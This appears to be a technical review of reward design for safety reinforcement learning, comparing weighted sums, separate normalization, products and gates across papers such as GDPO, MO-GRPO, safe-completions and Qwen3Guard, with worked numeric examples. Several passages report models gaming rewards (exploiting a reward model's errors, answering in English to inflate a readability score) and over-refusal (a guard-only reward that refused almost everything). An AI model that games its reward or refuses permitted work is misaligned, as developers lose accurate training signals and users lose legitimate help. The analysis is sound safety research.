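Benign prompts set an upper limit on the safety weight w. Suppose a judge gives a refusal a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0, and gives a helpful answer to an alarming but harmless question 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. The refusal earns w and the answer earns 0.8w + 0.9, so the answer scores higher only if w is below 4.5. A weight between 1 and 4.5 ranks the responses correctly in both examples. But guaranteeing every unsafe answer a negative advantage in groups of eight requires a weight above 7, which would rank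 the refusal above the helpful answer here.

*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in automated theorem proving, where a program checks each proof and other scores measure qualities such as brevity. With a composite reward, a correct proof can receive a negative advantage because it does badly on the other scores. GDEPO therefore lets the checker's verdict alone set the sign of the advantage, while the other scores change only its size. It applies this rule when the share of correct proofs in a group is below a threshold. On the wallet prompt, the rule would make A and B more likely and C and D less likely, whatever the weights. The full method also resamples failed problems and runs extra updates on hard ones, so its overall gains don't show how much the sign rule contributes.

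### Four added scores in a safety run

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company HydroX AI, describes an early safety experiment with GRPO. The researchers trained a small reward model to score responses from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, then added the four scores, each with a weight of 1. They collected 7,000 adversarial prompts, trained on 6,000 and held out 1,000 for evaluation. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, with four sampled responses per prompt and no KL term.

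| Model | Safety | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.42 → 0.70 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 |
| 7B | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 |
| 14B | 0.67 → 0.85 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 |

Safety rose most in every model, although it made up only a quarter of the reward and a polite, coherent and actionable unsafe answer could in principle outscore a bare refusal. Actionability rose along with safety on prompts designed to elicit unsafe behavior, which suggests that the actionability score didn't mainly reward compliance. When scores rise and fall together, their positive covariance increases each score's influence on the total, and the conflict between A and C hardly arises.

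The evidence is limited because the same reward model trained the models and produced the scores in the table. A model that had learned to exploit the reward model's errors would also score higher. In a small blind comparison, three annotators preferred the trained 7B model's response on 72% of 100 prompts and the original model's on 10%, so some of the improvement was visible to people. Li and colleagues infer from the actionability scores that the models didn't become too reluctant to answer valid requests, but adversarial prompts are a poor test of that, and the paper includes no over-refusal benchmark.

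Li and colleagues also trained the 0.5B model with a reward model that predicted the combined score directly. Safety reached 0.72, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 and the model refused somewhat more often than necessary. They conclude that separate scores keep the objectives in better balance. The experiment is weak support for this, since in both cases GRPO received one number per response, an estimate of the same total. The difference in results must come from the errors of the two reward models or from chance.

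### Standardizing each score first

MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) replaces the normalized total with a total of normalized scores:

A = z_s + z_h

Ichihara and colleagues prove that normalizing the scores before adding them gives each of K uncorrelated scores a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its original spread. Multiplying one score by 100 or adding a constant to it does not change the advantage.

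Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, use the same first step in a method called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. They allow weights, which multiply the standardized scores, and add a second normalization over the whole batch:

A = w_s·z_s + w_h·z_h, then Â = (A − μ_batch)/(σ_batch + ε)

The batch step is meant to keep the advantages from growing as a developer adds more scores. Without it, some of the paper's runs failed to converge. The standardized scores sum to zero in every group, so μ_batch is zero and the step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This can't change which response in a group ranks first. When the responses within many groups tie, σ_batch falls and the advantages in the remaining groups get larger.

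With equal weights, the wallet prompt gives these values before the batch step:

| Response | z_s | z_h | Separate normalization | Normalized sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bare refusal) | +1 | −1.39 | −0.39 | 0 |
| B (refusal with useful advice) | +1 | +0.28 | +1.28 | +1.41 |
| C (detailed instructions) | −1 | +1.39 | +0.39 | 0 |
| D (vague encouragement) | −1 | −0.28 | −1.28 | −1.41 |

Separate normalization breaks the tie between A and C in the wrong direction, so training now makes the theft instructions more likely and the refusal less likely.

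Within one group, separate normalization is a weighted sum with weights w_s/σ_s and w_h/σ_h. The standard deviation is 0.50 for the safety scores of A to D and 0.36 for their helpfulness scores, so if w_s and w_h are equal, a point of helpfulness counts 1.39 times as much as a point of safety. Separate normalization changes this ratio from group to group to keep each score's influence fixed. The plain sum keeps the ratio the same in every group, so each score's influence depends on how much the two scores vary within the group.

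### The argument that summing loses information

Liu, Dong and colleagues defend separate normalization with a small example. Two responses are each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, so each total is 0, 1 or 2. In plain GRPO, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the advantages −0.7071 and +0.7071 (or −1 and +1 if the population standard deviation is used instead of the sample one). They argue that (0, 2) should give a stronger signal than (0, 1), because one response satisfied both criteria and the other satisfied neither. Separate normalization gives (0, 2) advantages of −1.4142 and +1.4142, while (0, 1) and (1, 2) stay at −0.7071 and +0.7071 because their responses differ on only one reward.

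Dr. GRPO also separates (0, 2) from (0, 1), giving them advantages of ±1 and ±0.5. But Liu, Dong and colleagues count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and find that separate normalization produces many more as the number of responses or rewards grows. That count is a doubtful measure of quality, because adding random numbers to the rewards would also raise it.

One of the paper's examples doesn't work as described. In it, two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so the totals are (1, 1, 1). The paper states that GDPO then gives non-zero advantages. But the standardized rewards are (+0.58, +0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, +1.15), which cancel when weighted equally, so all three advantages are zero, as in plain GRPO.

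This cancellation affects a central case in safety training. Suppose a group contains seven bare refusals and one fully compliant answer to a harmful request, and helpfulness is scored pass-or-fail. Each refusal scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and the compliant answer scores 0 and 1. With equal weights, every advantage is zero under either method, so training does not discourage the compliant answer. With a safety-only reward, that answer would have an advantage of −2.65. Under both methods, any safety weight above the helpfulness weight makes the compliant answer's advantage negative and the refusals' advantages positive.

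*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on training models to caption images, proves a related result for decimal scores. If the other responses in the group stay fixed, plain GRPO can't distinguish two sets of scores that have the same total. The paper reports that normalizing the scores separately improved the captions. The theorem correctly describes the tie between A and C, but a developer who chooses equal weights has chosen to value a point of safety and a point of helpfulness equally. If they shouldn't be valued equally, the direct remedy is to change the weights.

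### Equal influence and the priority of safety

Standardizing the scores keeps one from dominating just because its values are larger. It also removes information about how large the differences are, and that loss matters more for safety than for most objectives.

For the wallet prompt, the advantage under the plain sum has a correlation of 0.71 with safety and 0.20 with helpfulness. Normalizing the scores separately makes both correlations 0.47, which reduces the influence of safety in this group. Ichihara and colleagues list as a limitation that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities are asymmetric, as with safety and style. They suggest weighting the standardized scores, as GDPO does, but leave the choice of weights to future work.

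Weights can restore the priority of safety in a particular group. For A to outrank C, the safety weight has to exceed 1.39 times the helpfulness weight. Whenever safety is pass-or-fail, the refusal and the unsafe answer are at least 2 apart in standardized safety. They are at most √(2G) apart in standardized helpfulness, which happens when they are at opposite ends of the scale and all other responses are halfway between. A safety-to-helpfulness weight ratio above √(G/2) is therefore always enough. This threshold is 2 for groups of eight and 5.7 for groups of 64, while for the plain sum it is 1 at any group size.

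The plain sum can work with a smaller safety weight because it preserves the size of each difference. Suppose the four helpfulness scores were 0.500, 0.506, 0.510 and 0.504, in the same order as before but a hundred times closer together. Separate normalization would give exactly the same advantages, so the theft instructions would still beat the refusal, now because of a 0.01-point difference in helpfulness. With the plain sum and equal weights, A and B would get about +1 and C and D about −1. Separate normalization therefore makes near-ties a problem within each score.

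When safety and helpfulness scores are normalized separately, near-ties in safety can cause over-refusal on benign prompts. Suppose a group contains two helpful answers with safety scores of 0.97 and helpfulness scores of 0.9, and two refusals with scores of 0.99 and 0. Adding the scores with equal weights and then normalizing gives the answers +1 and the refusals −1. Normalizing each score before adding gives all four responses zero, because it scales the safety gap of 0.02 and the helpfulness gap of 0.9 to the same size. With a safety weight of 2, chosen to protect against unsafe answers on harmful prompts, the refusals would get +1 and the answers −1. Adding before normalizing would still favor the answers at that weight. Rounding the safety scores to one decimal place would prevent the error in this example.

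Separate normalization also gives less weight to groups in which the scores conflict. Before the batch step, the advantages in a group have a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. This is 2 when the scores agree completely, 0.94 for the wallet prompt (ρ = −0.55), and 0 when they are exactly opposed. If the helpfulness score measures compliance with the request, conflicts occur mostly on harmful prompts, so those prompts have less influence than benign ones. Plain GRPO rescales the advantages in each group to a standard deviation of 1, unless all the responses in the group have the same combined score.

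Ichihara and colleagues tested opposed scores by training two models, Qwen and Llama, to follow instructions, using a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. Plain GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO left both almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44, and the results for Llama were similar. They regard staying near the original model as the best outcome when two equally important rewards conflict, but a developer who wants to make an unsafe model safer would regard it as a failure.

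Separate normalization protects safety better in one situation, when unsafe responses are rare and the helpfulness scores don't cancel the penalty. If seven of eight responses are safe, separate normalization gives the unsafe one −2.65 from the safety score, however widely helpfulness varies. If the scores are instead added with equal weights before normalization, and helpfulness is uncorrelated with safety and has a spread of 0.36, the unsafe response gets only −1.79 from safety.

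### Evidence from translation, tool calls and mathematics

The experiments that support separate normalization were done outside safety training. Many of them combine rewards on very different scales, which is the problem separate normalization was designed to solve.

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, which varied more. Plain GRPO raised Llama's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and the model began to answer in English, which scored highly on the readability measure. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% for Dr. GRPO and 68.8% for MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with the other two models.

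Two further tests suggest that simpler fixes achieve most of MO-GRPO's benefit. When Llama translated into Chinese, plain GRPO produced output in the wrong language 68.7% of the time, against 5.6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for the wrong language lowered these rates to 1.2% and 0.6%, and raised plain GRPO's win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. In the other test, the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used those fixed values throughout training. The model did not exploit the readability score under either this method or MO-GRPO, and MO-GRPO performed only slightly better. The researchers conclude that a reasonable reward scale matters more than normalizing within each group, though they warn that fixed values can make training unstable when the data change. A fixed scale would also avoid magnifying small differences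 in safety scores.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to choose the right program and pass it the right inputs. One reward, either 0 or 1, checked the output format. The other scored correctness from −3 to 3. They trained Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per prompt and averaged five runs per method. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard were:

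| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead was smaller: 40.87% against 39.20% in accuracy, and 82.23% against 81.64% in format.

An average of 0% means that none of the five runs without division by the standard deviation learned the format. The paper attributes this to unstable training, but a more specific cause may be that the format reward has a range of 1 and the correctness reward a range of 6, so format has little influence in most groups. Plain GRPO can still learn the format from groups where all responses have the same correctness score, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the format differences there as large as the correctness differences in other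 groups. Without that division, they stay much smaller. If this is right, a developer who combines Dr. GRPO with a weighted sum has to put the scores on comparable scales first. Safety and helpfulness scores that both run from 0 to 1 are already close to that.

The mathematics experiments avoid the mismatch in range because both rewards are either 0 or 1. The first rewards a correct answer and the second rewards staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO's largest accuracy gain over GRPO was with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on AIME, a set of competition problems, where it scored 29.4% against 23.1%. Neither method improved on the untrained model's 29.8%, but both greatly reduced the number of answers over the length limit. With the two larger models, GDPO was sometimes more accurate than GRPO and sometimes less. GDPO's answers exceeded the limit less often than GRPO's on all five benchmarks for all three models,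 for example 0.2% of the time against 2.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME.

That pattern fits the arithmetic for rare failures. Both methods satisfied the length limit almost completely within about 100 steps. After that, if one answer in a group of 16 violates the limit, the length reward contributes −3.87 to its advantage under separate normalization. If the rewards are summed before normalization, the contribution is about −1.7, assuming half the answers are correct and the two rewards are uncorrelated. By analogy, GDPO might help most with a model that is only occasionally unsafe.

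### Changing the weights

Developers often expect that lowering an objective's weight will reduce its influence proportionally. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. If the weights worked as intended, lower length weights should have allowed more long answers.

Lowering the length reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On AIME, the share of overlong answers changed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and by 1.3 and 0.6 with GDPO, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently increase it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, on AIME with both methods and on the easier MATH benchmark with GDPO alone. According to the paper, staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model maximizes the easy reward first unless its weight is very small.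 Giving the length reward only for correct answers, a form of gating, made the effect of changing the weights more predictable.

For plain GRPO, tied groups are part of the reason. When all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, or all are right, only the length reward varies. Its weight then cancels completely, as it did in Wang's experiment, so a weight of 0.25 pushes the model toward short answers as hard as a weight of 1. GDPO doesn't renormalize the total within the group, so the weight keeps its effect in tied groups.

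In safety training, a bare refusal is easier to learn than an answer that is both safe and useful, so lowering the safety weight from 1 to 0.75 may do little to reduce excessive refusals. The mathematics result makes this plausible, but a length limit and a safety judge differ too much for the same numbers to apply. If the training method adjusts the weight according to measured violations, developers don't have to guess it in advance.

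### GDPO on safety benchmarks

Chen and colleagues compared training methods, including GDPO, on Qwen3-8B. They measured the percentage of harmful responses on three benchmarks and the percentage of over-refusals on XSTest, then averaged the four percentages into a safety error.

| Measure (lower is better except for reasoning) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 27.74% | 28.74% |
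| Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | 2.24% | 2.56% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 30.10% | 31.50% |
| Refusals of benign prompts, XSTest | 2.00% | 1.60% |
| Average safety error | 15.52% | 16.10% |
| Average reasoning accuracy | 78.07% | 77.56% |

GDPO was slightly worse on all three harmfulness benchmarks and slightly better on over-refusal, as one would expect if separate normalization gave helpfulness more influence and safety less. But the differences are small, and each harmfulness figure comes from a single response per prompt. On XSTest, which has 250 benign prompts, 0.4 points is one prompt.

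The original model's average safety error was 19.57%, so both methods improved it only modestly. Chen and colleagues consider the groups in which every response is unsafe to be the most important. Normalizing the scores separately can't help with these groups, because equal safety scores remain equal after standardizing.

Chen and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each model or which scores GDPO normalized separately. If the run used only a safety score, GDPO had nothing to separate and amounted to plain GRPO with all the advantages in a batch multiplied by the same number. The comparison would then have tested the effect of this rescaling, so nearly equal results would be unsurprising.

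## Multiplying the scores or gating one on the other

A weighted sum lets a high helpfulness score make up for a safety score of zero, which is how the theft instructions tied with the bare refusal in the wallet example. A product reward prevents this because a safety score of zero makes the whole reward zero. A gated reward prevents it by counting helpfulness only if the safety score passes a threshold. After group normalization, the two methods give refusals very different advantages.

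### The safe-completions reward

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a product reward that OpenAI used in the safety training of GPT-5. A reward model gives each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h · s

The safety score is 1 if the response complies fully with the content policy and 0 if it clearly or severely violates it. Borderline and low-severity violations fall in between. The helpfulness score is high if the response is helpful either directly or indirectly. Direct helpfulness means carrying out the user's task. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying goals and well-being in another way, such as offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal clearly. A model that can't safely carry out the task can therefore still earn a high reward by helping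 indirectly.

OpenAI's earlier method rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, which made the wording of the request very important. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two questions that ask for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded question in full, with currents and battery types, and flatly refused the slightly more suspicious one. The product reward depends on what the answer contains, so the model should lose its reward for giving the same dangerous details in either case.

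The paper describes a reinforcement learning stage but doesn't name the algorithm, so its results are evidence about the reward and the training data used with it. They don't show how multiplying the scores works under GRPO.

### What safe-completion training achieved

The cleaner of the paper's two comparisons is between two models built with a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini, which differ only in whether their safety training taught them to refuse or to give safe completions. The other compares o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. The researchers tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses per prompt, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

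In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts may partly reflect the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2, and a response with concrete, appropriate alternatives 3. A model that learns to add advice to its refusals therefore gains at least a point by definition. The averages also cover only the responses graded safe, so they compare somewhat different sets of responses for the two models.

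Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| Measure | Refusal-trained | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

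These results make a good case for safe-completion training as a whole. They say less about multiplication. The new method also changed the supervised stage, where the model learned to choose between a direct answer, a high-level safe answer and a refusal with redirection. No run kept that stage and added the two scores in place of multiplying them. (In a driving experiment that did test a multiplicative reward against soft constraints, the product did worse.)

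### What normalization does to a product

On the wallet prompt, multiplying the scores gives A to D rewards of 0, 0.6, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.26, so the advantages are −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 and −0.58. Training favors B, the refusal with useful advice, but it pushes down A, the bare refusal, as hard as the detailed theft instructions. Taking the smaller of the two scores gives the same four rewards, and so the same result.

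Without B, the situation is worse. If a group contains only bare refusals and unsafe answers, every product is zero and all the responses tie. A group of seven refusals and one unsafe answer with full instructions therefore produces no update, although a safety-only reward would give the unsafe answer an advantage of −2.65. So early in training, when the model alternates between complying and saying "I'm sorry", multiplying the scores can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses.

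Indirect helpfulness repairs this, provided the judge gives a decent refusal more than zero. Suppose A briefly explains why it won't help, and the judge raises its helpfulness score accordingly:

| Helpfulness of A | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | −0.30 | +1.71 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0 | +1.63 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| 0.4 | +0.58 | +1.35 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

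In groups without a response like B, even a tiny score for refusals is enough to separate them from the instructions. If each of the seven refusals earns 0.01 and the instructions earn 0, GRPO's scale invariance turns that difference into the full advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. Under Dr. GRPO, a score of 0.01 would have almost no effect, so refusals would need a substantial score.

The credit for refusing also can't be too high, because the same judge scores benign prompts. If a polite refusal of a harmless question earns 0.4 and a mediocre but honest attempt to answer it earns 0.3, training favors the refusal. The judge therefore has to give no credit for explaining a refusal when the question was harmless.

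Apart from that, the product suits benign prompts. In the earlier example, a weighted sum ranked the helpful answer (0.8 for safety, 0.9 for helpfulness) above the refusal only if the safety weight was below 4.5. The product scores the helpful answer 0.72 and the refusal 0, with no weight to tune. Small differences between high safety scores, which caused over-refusal under separate normalization, also have little effect here.

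### Decimal safety scores bring the trade-off back

The argument that helpfulness can't make up for unsafe content holds only when the safety score s is exactly zero. A response with a minor violation that scores 0.6 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.54, more than a fully compliant response with a helpfulness of 0.5. In general, a response with perfect safety gets a higher reward only if its helpfulness is higher than the product of the other response's two scores.

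One result in the safe-completions paper looks like this trade-off. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit behavior, and Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity. A reward that penalizes minor violations only slightly would produce that pattern, though other parts of the training could have too. A developer who wants a larger penalty can square the safety score. The response with the minor violation then gets a reward of 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.32, which is lower than the compliant response's reward.

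When every response in a group is unsafe, group normalization can undo the effect of multiplying by the safety score. If all four safety scores are exactly zero, the products are tied and no response is reinforced. This improves on the weighted sum, which would reinforce the most detailed instructions. But a learned judge may give all four a safety score of 0.1. Normalization then cancels this common factor, and training favors the most detailed instructions, just as it did under the weighted sum. Rounding low safety scores down to zero prevents this.

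### Gates with a penalty

The simplest gate sets the reward to h if the response is safe and to −c if it is not, where c is a penalty the developer chooses. With c = 1, the wallet responses get rewards of 0, 0.6, −1 and −1, and their advantages are +0.51, +1.39, −0.95 and −0.95. The bare refusal now gets a positive advantage. Most developers would want this order, except that C and D tie because the gate ignores how bad an unsafe answer is.

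In any group that contains both safe and unsafe responses, any penalty above zero gives every unsafe response the lowest reward and therefore a negative advantage. The weighted sum guarantees this in groups of eight only if the safety weight is above 7.

A larger penalty doesn't improve the ranking, then, but it does change the distances:

| Penalty c | A | B | C and D | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
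| 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 1 | +0.51 | +1.39 | −0.95 | 0.88 |
| 5 | +0.88 | +1.11 | −1.00 | 0.23 |
| 10 | +0.94 | +1.06 | −1.00 | 0.12 |

The difference in reward between B and A is always 0.6. A larger penalty increases the group's standard deviation, and GRPO divides the 0.6 by that larger number. At c = 10 the two refusals have nearly the same advantage, so training barely favors the useful one. Under Dr. GRPO, which skips this division, the difference in advantage would stay at 0.6 for every penalty.

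When every response in a group is safe, none receives the penalty, so its size has no effect and helpfulness alone determines the advantages. Most groups are like this once the model rarely fails, so the compression matters mostly early in training or on hard prompts. When every response is unsafe, all the rewards equal −c, so the responses tie whatever the value of c.

The judge's error rate on benign prompts limits how large the penalty c can be. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless question scores 0.9, a refusal scores 0, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the helpful answers as unsafe. The average reward for answering is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1c, which is better than refusing only if c is below 8.1. If the judge flags 20%, the limit drops to 3.6. A very large penalty, chosen to make the model careful, can therefore teach it to refuse harmless questions that sound alarming.

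A gate also needs a threshold, and small differences in score near it can change the reward a lot. With a cutoff at 0.5, a response scoring 0.49 can receive the penalty while one scoring 0.51 receives full credit. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety training with GRPO, provides some evidence against thresholding. Its judge outputs the probability that a response is safe. Using that probability directly as the reward reduced successful attacks on HarmBench more than converting it to pass or fail first. The experiment used only a safety reward, so it doesn't test the rest of the gate.

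### Two rewards for Qwen3-4B

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compares a safety-only reward with a gated one. Qwen3Guard is a classifier that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detects refusals. In one experiment, the team used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without a visible reasoning stage.

The guard-only reward is 1 if the classifier labels both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward adds WorldPM, a reward model that scores helpfulness. Writing W for its score, the hybrid reward is

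- min(−10, W) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal
- W otherwise

If W is above −5, an unsafe response receives −10, a refusal receives −5, and any other response keeps its helpfulness score. So the hybrid reward has two gates, and it penalizes refusals even on harmful prompts.

The ranking of the wallet responses depends on the refusal detector. If it classifies B as a refusal, A and B both earn −5, and B gets no credit for its useful advice. If it classifies B as a safe answer and W is 0, the rewards are −5, 0, −10 and −10, which GRPO would convert to advantages of +0.30, +1.51, −0.90 and −0.90. In both cases refusing earns more than complying, and the second case also creates a strong incentive to give a safe answer.

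The team trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Like GRPO, GSPO standardizes rewards within a group, so the advantages are calculated the same way, but it applies clipping to whole responses rather than single tokens. The training prompts were all harmful, and the team had removed those on which eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe. The test set contained 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Because Qwen3Guard was used in training, two other models judged safety in the evaluation.

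| Mode and reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate on ArenaHard-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: untrained | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With reasoning: untrained | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Guard-only | 99.7% | 100% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

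The guard-only model became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. The model trained with the hybrid reward became much safer without refusing more often than it did before training, and it did slightly better on ArenaHard-v2, a benchmark of general helpfulness.

The safety of the hybrid model is less certain than the report's summary suggests. WildGuard rates 98.1% of the responses the hybrid model writes without reasoning as safe, but Qwen3-235B rates only 86.5% as safe, so the judges must disagree on at least 11% of them. They hardly disagree on the guard-only model, because refusals are easy to grade. A model that learns to answer harmful requests without refusing will write many borderline responses, which are harder to grade.

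The refusal column is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Most of the test prompts were harmful, and the report doesn't give a separate figure for the benign ones. The 5.3% refusal rate therefore shows mainly that the model found other ways to respond to harmful requests, not that it rarely refused benign ones. Training also lowered the hybrid model's accuracy with reasoning on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

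### A conditioned reward in mathematics

In their work on GDPO, Liu, Dong and colleagues tested what they call a conditioned reward, which adds a secondary score to the primary one only if the primary score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the secondary score is set to zero, with no penalty. In their mathematics experiment, an answer earned the point for staying within 4,000 tokens only if it was also correct.

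Without the gate, a wrong short answer and a correct long one both earn 1 point. With it, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 1 and a correct short one 2. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the gate gives them all 0, so the length reward no longer pushes the model toward shorter wrong answers.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME were:

| | Accuracy | Answers over the length limit |
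|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning the reward raised accuracy on AIME under both GRPO and GDPO, but it also produced many more long answers. A developer who puts correctness first would want that tradeoff. On the other four benchmarks, long answers also increased, but accuracy did not consistently rise. With GRPO, accuracy fell on three of them and did not change on the fourth. With GDPO, it rose on two, fell on one and did not change on the other. AIME has just 30 problems, so the 3.1-point gain under GRPO is about one problem.

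For safety training, the equivalent is to add a safety score of 0 or 1 to a helpfulness score h that counts only if the response is safe. A safe response then gets 1 + h and an unsafe one gets 0. These rewards are each one point higher than those of the simple gate with c = 1. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes, so the two designs have the same effect in training.

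Multiplying and gating are no longer equivalent when a developer normalizes the scores separately, as GDPO does. Separately normalizing the plain scores made the theft instructions more likely and the bare refusal less likely. Gating fixes this. With gated helpfulness scores of 0, 0.6, 0 and 0, the advantages before the batch step are +0.42 for A, +2.73 for B, and −1.58 for C and D. An unsafe response now has the lowest possible value on both scores, so no choice of positive weights can rank it above a safe one. In the group of seven refusals and one compliant answer, where the advantages previously cancelled to zero, the safety score now gives each refusal +0.38 and the compliant answer −2.65.

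### Gating on the model's own safety labels

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, gate the reward on whether the model has correctly assessed the danger. Their method trains models that take both images and text. Before answering, the model has to label the image, the text and the combination of the two as safe or unsafe, since a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can add up to a dangerous request. The reward is

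R = F · (0.5·T + 0.5·B)

F is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if not. T, which scores the labels, is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong, and otherwise 0.5 plus 0.25 for each of the other two labels that is correct. B is 1 only if the label for the combination is correct and the model refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. There is no graded helpfulness score, and a list of phrases such as "sorry" determines whether a response counts as a refusal.

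The gate can rank a harmful response above a refusal in the same group. A response that labels a dangerous request as safe but refuses it anyway earns 0, while one that labels the request correctly and then complies earns up to 0.5. Such mismatches should be uncommon because the model is instructed to act on its labels, but the formula doesn't prevent this ranking. Removing the label condition from B would give the refusal 0.5 too, which would at least make the two rewards equal.

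Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average safety score rose from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100 on tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safety training. Refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 21% to 20%, whereas fine-tuning the same model on an existing safety dataset raised them to 95%. These are strong results for training with 3,000 image-text pairs, but they don't show that the gates helped. Rong and colleagues compared the full reward only with versions that used the labels alone or the behavior alone, not with an ungated sum of the two.

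Gating on format, the F in this reward, is common. Kim and colleagues multiply a format reward by the safety or task reward, and *Safety Compliance* (2025), which trains a model to judge whether cases comply with safety rules, gives credit for a correct verdict only if the format is right. Under such a gate, a badly formatted refusal scores the same as a well-formatted harmful answer that earns zero. This does little damage once the model has learned the format, which is a reason to teach the format before reinforcement learning starts. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026) also gates on content. Its judge scores safety, task success, helpfulness and the use of reasoning tools, and the reward gives full credit for the tools only if safety and task success meet thresholds.

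### A veto applied after normalization

All of these gates change the reward, which GRPO then rescales. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the gate to the advantage instead. Its method, T²-GRPO, trains a model to act as a caregiver in conversations with a simulated dementia patient. A judge checks each conversation for serious violations, such as agreeing that the patient should take a second dose of medication.

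The method first computes a performance advantage from five scores. Three apply to the whole conversation, and two measure changes in the patient's distress and resistance after each turn. Within the group, T²-GRPO replaces each score with its rank, spaced evenly from −1 for the lowest to +1 for the highest. The sum of five ranks lies between −5 and +5. The final advantage is

- the performance advantage, if the conversation has no violation
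- −λ, with λ = 16, if it has one

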